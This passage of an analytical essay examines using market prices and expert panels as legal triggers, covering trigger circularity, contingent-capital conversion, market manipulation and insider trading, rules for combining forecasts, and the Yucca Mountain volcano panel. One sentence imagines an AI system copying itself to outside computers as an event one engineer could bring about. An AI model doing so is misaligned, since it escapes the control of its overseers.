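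*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) models officials who use a company's share price to decide whether to intervene. In the model, traders know the company's true condition, while the official sees only the price and a rough private estimate. Suppose, to simplify the model, that a regulator wants to rescue banks worth less than $50 billion, and that a rescue adds $10 billion to a bank's value. A bank worth $45 billion then trades at $55 billion because traders expect a rescue, which is also the price of a bank worth $55 billion that they don't expect to be rescued. The regulator can always tell the two apart only if its own estimate is accurate to within $5 billion either way. With a much worse estimate there is no equilibrium, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trade. So the regulator in this model needs good information of its own, even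 though traders know the bank's true condition.

A trigger that binds the regulator in advance to a rule based on one price does not solve this. Bond and colleagues prove that under any such rule the regulator departs from its preferred policy over a range at least as wide as the effect of the intervention, which is $10 billion here. The rule works only if each level of danger produces a different price.

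A duty that grows with the price can do that. Suppose the law requires no spares when the price is 1 cent, a full stock at 8 cents and a proportionate share in between, and that half the stock gives half the protection. In the original example, the price settles at 4.5 cents with half the stock in place, and the forecast is correct. If the risk were 16% without spares and 2% with a full stock, the price would settle at 6 cents with five-sevenths of the stock in place. The price now rises with the danger, but in the original example the legislature gets only half the stock it wanted. *Market-Based Mechanisms* (Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi, 2021) characterises everything a decision-maker can achieve by responding to market outcomes, including when manipulation or multiple equilibria are a concern. Circularity therefore restricts the choice of rule but doesn't prevent the law from using markets.

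Bond and colleagues also found that adding a second market, in contracts that pay out if the regulator intervenes, restores the regulator's preferred policy in their model, however poor its own information is. Suppose the blackout contract trades at 1 cent and the contract on the duty trades near $1. If engineers know that the transformers remove seven-eighths of the risk, the risk without them must be 1%/(1 − 7/8), or 8%, and the regulator should impose the duty. If the contract on the duty trades near zero, the same 1-cent price means that the risk without the transformers is 1%. The statute would have to compare its 5% level with the calculated risk without the transformers instead of the price. The engineers' figure is a simple version of the explicit model that Bernanke and Woodford wanted.

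Markets that forecast official decisions are difficult to run. In *Promoting Regulatory Prediction*, Masur and Nash (2022) point to thin trading, manipulation and the division of authority among parts of government. They also doubt whether officials, who probably know most about future decisions, could trade legally and ethically. If one regulator made the decision on a fixed date, that would solve only the problem of divided authority.

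Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, show that a government that learns from prices can also weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. A trader who discovers that the blackout risk is 8% could buy contracts at 4 cents. But if those purchases set off the duty, the contracts will be worth 1 cent, so the trader does better not to buy.

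### Bonds that convert at a market price

Some banks issue contingent capital, bonds that turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble. Economists have proposed using the bank's share price as the trigger, which would make these bonds work much like a legal rule triggered by a price.

Suppose a bank has 10 million shares and a $20 million bond that converts when the share price falls to $5. The bank's value in this table is what remains after it has paid all its debts except the bond.

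| New shares for bondholders | Bank's value | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | $75 million | $5.50 | $5.36 | No conversion |
| 10 million | $80 million | $6.00 | $4.00 | Either price is consistent |
| 2 million | $66 million | $4.60 | $5.50 | Neither price is consistent |

At $5 a share, 4 million new shares are worth exactly $20 million, so conversion moves no value between the two groups. If the bondholders receive 10 million shares instead, conversion favours them, and traders could rightly expect either conversion or no conversion. If they receive 2 million, conversion favours the shareholders. This produces the same contradiction as with the transformers, because the share price is low enough to require conversion only if the bonds don't convert.

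In a 2015 Journal of Finance paper, Sundaresan and Wang modelled a bank whose shares trade continuously while the value of its assets varies at random. They stated that a single equilibrium price exists only if conversion transfers no value, and that this condition must hold at all times up to and including conversion. This would have ruled out terms that punish shareholders and managers for taking too much risk.

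Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, showed that the 2015 theorem was wrong. They found an error in its proof and showed that the condition has to hold only at conversion, so a single equilibrium can exist even when conversion penalises shareholders. Several prices are possible in static examples like the one in the table, but not in their continuous-time model. The 2015 theorem therefore does not prove that punitive price triggers are unworkable. But the correction concerns terms that favour bondholders, and does not help with a trigger like the one for transformers, where the response pushes the price back across the trigger level.

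### Asking for the risk without the duty

A drafter can avoid the contradiction by asking for the probability of a blackout if the duty does not take effect. That probability is 8% whether or not the duty later takes effect. Experts can estimate it, but once operators have bought the transformers, nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Traders can answer the same question through the second contract in Hanson's plan, which refunds everyone if the duty takes effect. They gain from being accurate only if the price stays below 5 cents. Above that they expect their money back, so they have little reason to care whether the price is 8 cents or 30. Someone who wants the duty can buy at almost any price, because they get a full refund if it takes effect. An operator who wants to avoid the duty risks losing money by selling contracts too cheaply, because those contracts stay in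 force if the duty doesn't take effect.

The contracts that stay in force are also a biased sample. We can use their results to check the accuracy of forecasts below 5%, but not of higher ones. The bias is worse when the regulator has discretion over whether to impose the duty. Suppose an unpublished engineering report will show either a fragile grid with a 14% risk or a sturdy one with a 2% risk, and traders think the two equally likely. The average risk without the duty is 8%. But if the regulator imposes the duty only when the grid is fragile, the contracts stay in force only when it is sturdy, so they trade at 2 cents.

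Random exceptions would remove both faults. The regulator would leave the duty off in one case in twenty, chosen by lot, whatever the market price, and would cancel the contracts in all other cases. When the risk is 8%, leaving the duty off adds 7 percentage points of risk. If a blackout costs $200 billion, the expected loss is $14 billion, or $12 billion after subtracting the $2 billion saved on transformers. A one-in-twenty chance of that loss costs $600 million on average. A legislature might accept this for small, frequent risks, but it would be indefensible for a risk of extinction.

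### Slanted answers from experts and the public

An expert who believes the risk is 2% but wants the duty to apply can say 20%. In a panel of fifteen, this raises the mean by 1.2 percentage points. It can also raise the median. If the median is 4% and the next answer above it is 5%, the same change raises the median to 5% and sets off the duty. Experts who are already above the median cannot raise it by exaggerating.

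An expert who puts the risk at 4%, but thinks the duty would be sensible at 3%, may round up to 5% without feeling dishonest. AI developers who forecast the risks of their own models are tempted to round down.

Organised groups can distort public surveys, especially ones that anyone may answer. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Random samples are much harder to flood. If a campaign has 400,000 members among roughly 260 million American adults, a random sample of 2,000 will include about three of them. The campaign can still advertise just before the survey, and the Harvard audience's higher estimates after an hour of discussion suggest this might work.

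### Traders who move the price

*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) distinguishes three ways to manipulate a market: spreading false information, trading, and causing the event itself. Macey and Enriques treat the first as ordinary fraud and consider the second usually self-defeating. An exchange can create new contracts without limit, so nobody can corner the supply. Contracts also trade continuously until they settle, so there is no daily closing price to distort.

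A legal trigger weakens this argument. A rule that uses the price at noon on 1 March creates a closing price, and a manipulator can profit outside the market. Suppose the correct price is 6 cents and the grid operators want it at 4. They might have to sell ten million contracts to better-informed traders at an average loss of 2 cents each. They would lose $200,000 and tie up $9.6 million as security, but avoid a $2 billion bill for transformers.

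The risk of large losses doesn't deter every trader. In the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign, one trader on the exchange Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi analysed the trades but could not establish the trader's motive.

High trading volume doesn't guarantee a reliable price. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume was wash trading, in which people in effect trade with themselves. One motive is to earn the rewards that some platforms give active users. Such trades needn't affect the price, but they would defeat a statutory requirement that a market reach a minimum volume before its price can be used.

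### Insiders and people who can cause the event

In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York brought the first American criminal case for insider trading on a forecasting market, charging an army master sergeant with using classified information about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Harvard Gazette's *Would it be fair if you could bet on date of your college reunion?*, the soldier took part in the operation and allegedly made more than $400,000. In May, prosecutors and the CFTC brought cases against a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million using the company's unreleased list of popular searches.

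Macey and Enriques would punish traders who breach a duty of confidence, but they oppose a general ban on trading with private information. They argue that an accurate price is the only useful thing these markets produce, and that informed traders make it more accurate. They also think insider trading is rare. Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 967 of about 1.72 million Polymarket accounts as likely insiders. Those accounts made up roughly 0.2% of trading volume.

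That count may be too low. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir warn that a method based on track records can miss someone who knows one secret and bets once. Macey and Enriques expect most insiders to behave this way. The Harvard law professor Howell Jackson told the Gazette that policing these markets is much harder than policing the stock market, because thousands of contracts cover almost anything and anyone might have inside information. Macey and Enriques reply that a large bet from a new account is conspicuous in a thin market. But public trading records may show only the account, not who owns it or how the owner got the information.

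Insider trading doesn't always make the market price more useful to officials. Mitts and Ofir examined suspicious bets that Maduro would be out of power by 31 January 2026. The bets made about $485,000 on $38,500, at an average price of 7.4 cents, but they seem to have had little effect on the price, so an official watching the market would have learned almost nothing from them.

Macey and Enriques worry more about "corruption-prone" contracts, whose outcomes a trader can materially influence. They want exchanges and the CFTC to refuse to list these contracts. Macey, in *Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities*, compares this with Britain's Life Assurance Act 1774. Rather than rely on murder prosecutions, the Act stopped people from insuring the lives of strangers.

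Nobody can cause a solar storm, but a repair manager could prolong a blackout from six days to seven. A contract on whether an AI system will copy itself to outside computers would be even easier to manipulate, because one engineer might be able to make that happen. Officials control whether the duty takes effect, so the second market that Bond and colleagues propose would also be prone to corruption. A legislature that wanted both this second market and a rule against corruption-prone markets would need to exempt the second market from the rule and ban the officials involved from trading in it.

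### Defences and their costs

Averaging a price over thirty days makes it more expensive to trigger the rule by manipulating the price briefly. If the price is normally 4 cents, a trader who can control it for only one day has to raise it to 34 cents to bring the average to 5 cents. But averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk. If the risk jumps from 1% to 9% and the price follows immediately, the average takes fifteen days to reach 5 cents.

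With a panel of fifteen experts, the regulator can drop the two highest and two lowest answers and average the rest. This stops two people from distorting the result with extreme answers, but not three who work together. It also discards the warning of an honest expert who has noticed something the others missed.

Secret or random selection makes experts harder to lobby. The regulator could question sixty specialists and then draw lots to decide which fifteen answers count. An industry that had won over six of the sixty would, on average, have one or two allies among the fifteen. But questioning sixty people costs about four times as much as questioning fifteen, and if their names stay secret, outsiders can't point out conflicts of interest.

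Scoring experts on questions with known answers exposes carelessness, but an expert can answer those questions honestly and slant only the forecast that sets off the duty. To prevent this, payment for accuracy has to outweigh whatever the expert stands to gain from the duty.

A legislature can also reduce the reward for distorting a forecast by making the forecast's legal effect less automatic. In a passage that Woolsey quotes, Bernanke and Woodford suggest that a central bank could explain its policy in public testimony and comment on private forecasts that differ from its own. Similarly, the law could require the energy regulator to respond to a forecast of 5% by either imposing the duty or publishing its reasons for not doing so within sixty days. Someone who moved the forecast could then make the regulator consider the duty but not impose it, and the regulator could consider whether traders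 had already allowed for the duty. However, a regulator reluctant to act could keep publishing reasons instead.

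## Combining forecasts that disagree

Honest forecasters can give probabilities that differ by a factor of hundreds, but a regulator needs a single number to compare with the trigger's threshold. Suppose five specialists put the chance of a week-long blackout within ten years at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Whether the legal duty applies can depend entirely on how the regulator combines these estimates.

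### Five rules, one set of answers

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean of the five forecasts is 66.1/5, or 13.2%. The 50% forecast contributes 10 of those 13.2 percentage points, so the mean would be 10% even if the other four forecasters had said zero.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. It would still be 5% if the most worried forecaster said 99%.

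The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability to odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

o = p / (1 − p)

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = combined odds / (1 + combined odds)

The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Their product is 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, and the fifth root of that is 0.0358, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so many writers call this rule "averaging log odds".

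A performance-weighted mean gives each forecaster a weight w, based on test scores such as Cooke's, with all the weights adding up to 1:

weighted mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If the five forecasters earned weights of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%, in the order above, the combined forecast is 4.3%. With the weights in reverse order, it is 24%.

Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the combined odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring odds of 0.0358, a probability of about 3.5%, gives odds of 0.0013, a probability of about 0.1%.

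| Aggregation rule | Combined forecast | 10% trigger | 4% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.2% | Duty applies | Duty applies |
| Median | 5% | No duty | Duty applies |
| Performance-weighted mean (first set of weights) | 4.3% | No duty | Duty applies |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | No duty | No duty |
| Geometric mean of odds, squared | 0.1% | No duty | No duty |

### What the forecasters know and how they err

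The best way to combine forecasts depends on where they came from. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for cases where one forecaster is roughly right, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which one is right. Each of the five then has a one-in-five chance of being the good one, and the chance of a blackout is 13.2%. The mean also suits a threshold that a legislature has derived from costs, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. A one-in-five chance that the risk is 50% justifies a lot of spending, however confident the other four forecasters are.

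No formula that uses only the forecasters' numbers can be right in both of the following cases, which two readers of the post suggested. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket seem worth buying. In the second, ten people give the same estimates for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, but here the tenth person's estimate should be trusted. The other nine guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus.

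The median works well in the lottery case, where the outlier is wrong, but badly in the virus case. A panel that has discussed its estimates may be more like the virus case, since a member who has heard everyone else's arguments and still disagrees may have a good reason.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense if forecasters have much the same evidence and tend to be wrong by similar factors in both directions, so someone who should say 1% is about as likely to say 0.5% as 2%. It can also work when some forecasters have more evidence than others. One reader of the blog post simulated well-calibrated forecasters who all followed the same stream of news but stopped at different times. The geometric mean of odds beat the average of probabilities, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from forecasters who had seen more of the news.

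The drawback of the geometric mean of odds is that one very low answer can lower it sharply. If the least worried of the five specialists said one in a million instead of 0.1%, it would fall from 3.5% to 0.9%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. An answer of zero would make the combined forecast zero, whatever the others said, and some participants in the 2022 tournament did answer zero. A statute that uses this rule therefore needs to set a floor, for example by counting any answer below 0.01% as 0.01%.

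Extremizing is for forecasters who have different evidence. In an example from the blog post, two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each end up at 25%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would go down to 10%. But if the experts had started at 10% and each found independent evidence that raised their estimate to 25%, someone with both pieces would go up to 50%. Both experts end up at 25% in either case, so the correction depends on their starting point.

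*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes this point in general terms. A weighted average of calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate, which is how often such events happen. Pushing the average towards 0 or 1 is sure to help only if the base rate is 50%. For a rare event, the forecast should move away from the base rate, which can mean moving up. If the five specialists all started from a base rate of 1%, their combined forecast of 3.5% already indicates a higher risk than usual. Doubling its distance from 1%, measured in log odds, gives 11%, whereas squaring the odds gave 0.1%. Nobody knows the base rate of an event that has never happened, so a drafter can't be sure which way to move the forecast.

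### Properties that conflict

If exactly one of several events will happen, their probabilities should add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three regional grids will be the first to fail. One expert gives the three grids 50%, 25% and 25%, a second gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The mean is a third for each grid, which adds up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each grid 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, and the median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%.

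If a regulator scaled the three figures up to total 100%, as another reader of the blog post suggested, the first grid's figure would rise from 32.5% to 33.3% just because someone also asked about the other two. An official could therefore raise a figure to a 33% threshold by adding questions to the form.

The result also shouldn't depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after the regulator combines the forecasts. Suppose a failed transformer test doubles everyone's odds of a blackout. If the five specialists revise their forecasts first, the new mean is 19.3%. If an official instead doubles the odds of the old mean, the result is 23.4%, which is enough to set off a 20% trigger. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.7% either way.

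Statisticians proved in the 1980s that no reasonable rule can both base the combined probability of each event only on the forecasts for that event and give the same result whether the forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined. When there are at least three possible outcomes, a weighted mean is the only rule that meets the first condition and always produces probabilities that add up to one. But it meets the second condition only if one forecaster has all the weight.

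The time horizon creates a similar problem. Suppose two forecasters put the risk at 0.1% and 10% a year. The mean is 5.05% a year, or 40% over ten years. If each forecaster works out a ten-year figure first, they get 1% and 65%, with a mean of 33%. If one forecaster is right and nobody knows which, 33% is the correct answer, because each year without the event would be evidence for the lower estimate. The regulator should therefore ask for the probability over the statute's horizon instead of converting yearly figures afterwards.

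### What has worked on settled questions

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) was an early large test, using forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate rule. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median.

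*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 rules for combining forecasts on three sets of questions. The first set had 25 questions about whether published research findings had held up when other scientists repeated the studies, and the other two had 155 and 304 questions about world events. An extremized mean did best overall, and the plain mean and the median were often among the worst, but the differences were small. Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 on the first set, from 0.09 to 0.10 on the second and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the third.

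Two conditions in this study helped extremizing. The researchers chose its strength using the known answers, which aren't available when a real forecast is made. The plain mean was also on the correct side of 50% for more than 84% of the questions, so pushing it further from 50% usually helped. Hanea and colleagues warn that extremizing will do badly where forecasters are less often right.

On about 850 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds again beat the median, and the median beat the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than switching between these averaging methods. Raising the odds to the power of 2.5 made one of the two accuracy scores worse, while a power of 1.5 seemed to help. Metaculus users were too cautious before 2020 but much better calibrated afterward, so a correction that suited the earlier forecasts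 could make the later ones less accurate.

Theory helps to explain these mixed results. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, the mean forecast can be underconfident even when every forecaster is well calibrated, because disagreement pulls it towards the middle. But if the individual forecasters are overconfident, averaging can improve calibration. Using a model where forecasters have different information, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that moving the mean slightly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, is more likely to help than to harm.

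Combining forecasts also helps less when the forecasters all make the same mistake. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tested 15 AI language models on 254 questions from prediction markets, notes that a crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen member is often modest. The advantage depends on the members' errors being only weakly correlated. If all five specialists rely on the same faulty record of past storms, no method of combining their forecasts can correct the resulting error.

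Good evidence supports performance weights, but it comes from estimates of quantities such as repair times. Hanea and colleagues point out that scoring people reliably on the probabilities they give to events takes many more test questions. A regulator who can't run such a test should not weight experts by reputation instead. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, advise against weights based on anything except past performance on similar tasks, and cite studies of self-ratings, peer ratings and citation counts in support.

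### Why rare events are different

Few of the events in these tests were rare. In the study of 21 rules, which used three sets of questions, the answer was yes for 52%, 19% and 26% of the questions in each set, respectively. A rule that works for such questions may be wrong for an event with a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and extremizing may push the forecast in the wrong direction.

The Brier score is also a poor test of forecasts of small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of each event is 3.5% and an aggregation rule always gives 0.1%. The forecast is 35 times too low, but over many such events this would worsen the average score by only about 0.001. That is a fraction of the gaps between the best and worst rules in the study, so a rule could rank first and still be useless for a trigger set at 1%. Logarithmic scores penalise this kind of error more heavily, but they too are informative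 only if enough rare events happen.

Most of the geopolitical questions also had answers within about a year, so researchers could check whether a group's forecasts were too cautious or too bold. Nobody has a similar record of accuracy for forecasts of national blackouts or human extinction.

### Two camps with different models

Suppose ten engineers agree about how likely a severe solar storm is but disagree about repairs. Five think crews can bypass damaged transformers within days, and put the chance of a week-long blackout at 0.1%. The other five think crews will have to wait months for new transformers, and put it at 20%. Taking the mean of the ten forecasts gives about 10%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.6%, but none of the engineers believes either number.

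On another panel, all ten engineers say 10%, because they agree about repairs and are unsure only whether a big enough storm will come. The two panels have almost the same mean but call for different responses. A trial repair would tell the second panel nothing new, but it could show which of the first panel's camps is right and move the estimate close to 0.1% or 20%, so in the first case the regulator might run one before ordering any transformers.

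In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The mean of these two medians is 1.7% and their geometric mean of odds is 1.1%, so a 1.5% trigger would be met using the mean but not the geometric mean. Pooling all the individual answers would be no better, because the result would depend on how many people of each kind the organisers had invited, and the disagreement between the two groups would remain unresolved.

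Hanea, Hemming and Nane note that when schools of thought diverge, some researchers would rather give the decision-maker a portfolio of separate estimates than combine them. The EPA staff white paper similarly says that some sets of judgments can't be meaningfully combined. Even when analysts do combine judgments, it recommends keeping each expert's view visible and testing how much the result depends on the method of combining them. But a legal trigger must either apply or not, so a drafter who doesn't use a single combined probability needs some other test.

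### Ranges, shares and sets of probabilities

The simplest alternative is to report the range, which in the blackout example runs from 0.1% to 50%. This is honest, but it doesn't help a grid operator decide whether to buy transformers. The full range also tends to widen as the panel grows, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone with an extreme view.

A share rule applies the duty if a stated share of the experts put the probability at or above the level. With the five blackout forecasts, it works like this:

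| Level | Forecasters at or above it | If the law requires 2 of 5 | If the law requires 3 of 5 | If the law requires 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | Duty applies | Duty applies | Duty applies |
| 4% | 3 | Duty applies | Duty applies | No duty |
| 10% | 2 | Duty applies | No duty | No duty |
| 20% | 1 | No duty | No duty | No duty |

Requiring three of five answers to be above the level is the same as using the median. Requiring two of five lets a minority set off the duty but still takes more than one worried person. Someone whose answer is already above the level gains nothing by exaggerating, and an answer of zero has no more effect than any other answer below the level. The public can also follow the calculation easily. The EPA white paper cites a similar count as an example of clear reporting. That count comes from a 1995 climate study, which stated how many of its 13 responses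 fell into each of two ranges.

Like the level, the required share of forecasts is a choice about how cautious to be, so the legislature should set it. If three of five forecasts meet the level, that doesn't mean the event has a 60% chance of happening.

The main weaknesses of share rules are that they treat an expert who says 9.9% the same as one who says zero, and that small differences in wording can change the result. If the law said "above 10%" instead of "at or above 10%", only one of the five specialists would count toward the share. When experts are split into camps, the result also depends on how many seats each camp has on the panel, so the regulator has to choose the panel by published criteria before anyone gives a number.

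Another approach is to keep a set of probabilities, here everything from 0.1% to 50%, and ask which decisions make sense across the whole set. Suppose the transformers cost $2 billion and would prevent a $40 billion loss, so the right threshold is 5%. The expected loss from doing nothing is between $40 million and $20 billion. Buying the transformers is better than doing nothing at the top of the set and worse at the bottom, so the set alone doesn't determine whether to buy them.

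The α-maxmin formula from Farber's discussion of catastrophes can settle whether to buy. Buying is worthwhile once α, the weight on the worst case, is above about 0.1, so even a slightly cautious official would buy. But that threshold depends on the most worried specialist's forecast, and would rise to about 0.5 if that person had said 10% instead of 50%. Sets of probabilities show how much caution a decision requires, but they give the most extreme panel members a lot of influence.

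### What the statute should say

For a small panel and a rare event, a share rule set at about two in five forecasters is a good default. It keeps the mean's main advantage, giving weight to a minority's warning, without letting one forecaster decide the outcome. The mean is better if the legislature derived the level from costs, thinks one of several rival models is right, and trusts the panel not to exaggerate. The statute should not include extremizing unless the same forecasters' record on similar questions shows which way to correct them.

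The regulator should publish every answer, without names if necessary, and show what the other formulas would have given. If the results fall on both sides of the level that triggers the duty, readers will know that the duty depends on the choice of formula. The legislature still has to choose that formula before anyone sees the forecasts. If it writes only that the duty applies when specialists put the risk at 10% or more, an official who wants the duty can report the mean of the five answers above, 13.2%, and one who opposes it can report the median, 5%. Both figures are correct, so a statute that sets a level but no formula lets whoever combines the answers decide whether the duty applies.

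## Volcano forecasts for the Yucca Mountain repository

Yucca Mountain is a desert ridge about 160 km north-west of Las Vegas, where the US Department of Energy (DOE) planned to bury spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste. Several small volcanoes lie nearby, and the youngest erupted about 80,000 years ago, some 20 km south of the site. Magma rising into the tunnels could damage the waste containers, and an eruption could carry waste out with the ash. Whether DOE had to include this danger in its safety assessment depended on the danger's probability, which could be estimated only by judgment.

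DOE leaves events with less than one chance in 100 million per year out of the assessment. This limit appears in an EPA rule, 40 CFR 197.36, and a matching Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 63.342. It equals 10 in a billion, and the yearly chances in the rest of this section are also in billionths. In 1996 ten volcanologists put the yearly chance of magma reaching the repository at 15 in a billion.

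Until 2008 EPA stated the limit as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, rather than one in 100 million per year. Rechard, Freeze and Perry (2014), in *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, point out that the two versions can differ for failures that don't depend on time. For example, a 1-in-20,000 chance that a container is faulty when it goes into the mountain is below the old limit but far above one in 100 million. The yearly version also lets DOE ignore bigger risks over longer periods, because one in 100 million per year adds up to about 1% over a million years.

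### How the panel worked

DOE paid for the panel and hired a consulting firm, Geomatrix, to run it. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes the process. The organisers asked 22 earth scientists for nominations, received more than 70 names and invited 17 people, of whom ten accepted. The work took about 18 months. Members agreed to work 25 days each, and many worked far more.

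The panel followed most of the usual steps for structured expert judgement, with a few additions. Members visited the volcanoes and found the first trip so useful that they asked for a second. Outside scientists came to the workshops to argue for rival theories. Panel members could also argue for their own theories, but then had to weigh all the theories neutrally. The organisers rehearsed the interview on a colleague before the real ones, which took two days each.

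Nobody asked the volcanologists for the final probability. They supplied its components, and the organisers did the calculation. Its simplest form is:

yearly chance = (N / T) × (a / A)

The yearly chance that a volcanic event hits the repository is roughly the rate of past events in the region times the repository's share of the region's area. Geologists know of eight events in the region in the last 1.8 million years, or 4.4 per million years. If one event in 300 would hit the repository, the yearly chance is 15 in a billion. If it's one in 500, the chance is 9 in a billion, which is below the limit.

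The volcanologists' versions were more elaborate. They had to choose which past period best predicts the future, where to draw the boundaries of volcanic zones and how many buried volcanoes to add. George Walker, for example, allowed for anything from no hidden events to four times as many as geologists had found. Members who were unsure gave weights to several alternatives. Suppose a volcanologist gives 60% weight to a zone that excludes the mountain, implying a yearly chance of 4, and 40% to a zone that includes it, implying 30. The mean is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 30, or 14.4, which is above the limit even though the volcanologist thinks the true rate is probably below it.

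Coppersmith and Perman planned from the start to weight all ten members equally, and designed the process to justify this. All members had the same data, the organisers could remove a member who broke the rules, and each member had to agree that the others' interpretations were valid alternatives. Cooke would instead have weighted the members by how well they answered test questions with known answers.

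### Ten answers and one limit

Each member's components produced a range of possible yearly chances. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives these results, in billionths:

| Volcanologist | Mean | 90% range | Mean compared with the limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 | 0.09–4.3 | Below |
| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 | 0.7–18 | Below |
| George Walker | 5.8 | 1.0–15 | Below |
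| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.3–31 | Below |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 | 0.7–35 | Above |
| Richard Carlson | 14 | 1.0–45 | Above |
| Richard Fisher | 18 | 3.4–41 | Above |
| Michael Sheridan | 18 | 2.9–47 | Above |
| William Hackett | 30 | 5.6–78 | Above |
| George Thompson | 33 | 7.2–74 | Above |

Nine of the ten ranges include the limit. Only Duffield was confident about which side of it the true value was on. He expected future volcanoes to stay in Crater Flat, the basin west of the mountain, and relied mostly on the recent past.

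The published result, 15, is the mean of the ten members' distributions, weighted equally. The 1996 study doesn't give the median of the ten members' means, which is 12.5, or their geometric mean, which is about 10.7, but both can be calculated from the table. All three figures are above the limit, though the geometric mean is only just above it.

But a fourth average is below the threshold. The organisers also merged the ten full distributions into one, and NRC's *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain*, a 2008 report by one of its advisory committees, puts the median of the result at 9 in a billion. An official who used that median could have left volcanoes out of the assessment. The rule refers to events "estimated to have less than one chance" in 100 million, but doesn't specify which average counts as the estimate. In practice, people used the mean. That was the better reading,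 because the rule depends on how likely the event is, which in the 60–40 example was 14.4 in a billion.

The committee reported that seven of the ten means were "at or above" the limit, which is true only if Kuntz's mean of 9.9 is rounded up to 10. A rule that required seven of the ten means to reach the limit would have depended on that rounding.

### What counted as a hit

The definition of the event changed the result more than the choice of average did. The panel counted any magma that entered the repository, whether or not it reached the surface. Magma rises through cracks in thin sheets called dikes, which can be several kilometres long, so a dike from a volcano outside the repository can still enter it. As a test, the organisers repeated the calculation treating each volcanic event as a single point, and counted it only if the point fell inside the repository or within 250 metres of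 it.

| How the calculation treats a volcanic event | Mean yearly chance of a hit, in billionths |
|---|---|
| A dike in a random position relative to the event's location | 15 |
| A dike centred on the event's location | 14 |
| A point | 5.7 |

Treating events as points lowered the estimate by about 60%, which put it below the limit. Replacing the mean with the geometric mean lowers the original estimate by about a quarter. A rule that referred only to "a volcano at the site" would have allowed events to be treated either as points or not.

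In the simple formula, the chance is also proportional to the repository's area. When DOE changed the repository's layout, analysts recalculated the panel's result and got 17. If DOE had split the site into two equal halves and assessed them separately, each would have had a chance of 8.5, which is below the limit, and both assessments would have left out volcanoes. As with a risk split into many pathways, the remedy is to apply the limit to the total.

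Experts also have to decide what counts as one event. Several cones in Crater Flat formed about 1.1 million years ago. In *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, the 2008 study that revised the panel's work, one volcanologist lists them both as separate events and as a single event with three or four cones. Counting them as one lowers the rate of events but makes each event bigger, and so more likely to hit the repository.

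### Whether another panel would have agreed

Coppersmith and Perman first tested this by recalculating the result for every possible smaller panel drawn from the ten members. The mean varied relatively little among panels with more than five members. They then assumed that the members were typical of qualified volcanologists and simulated a thousand new panels, each by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. They concluded that repeating the whole exercise would probably not give a significantly different answer.

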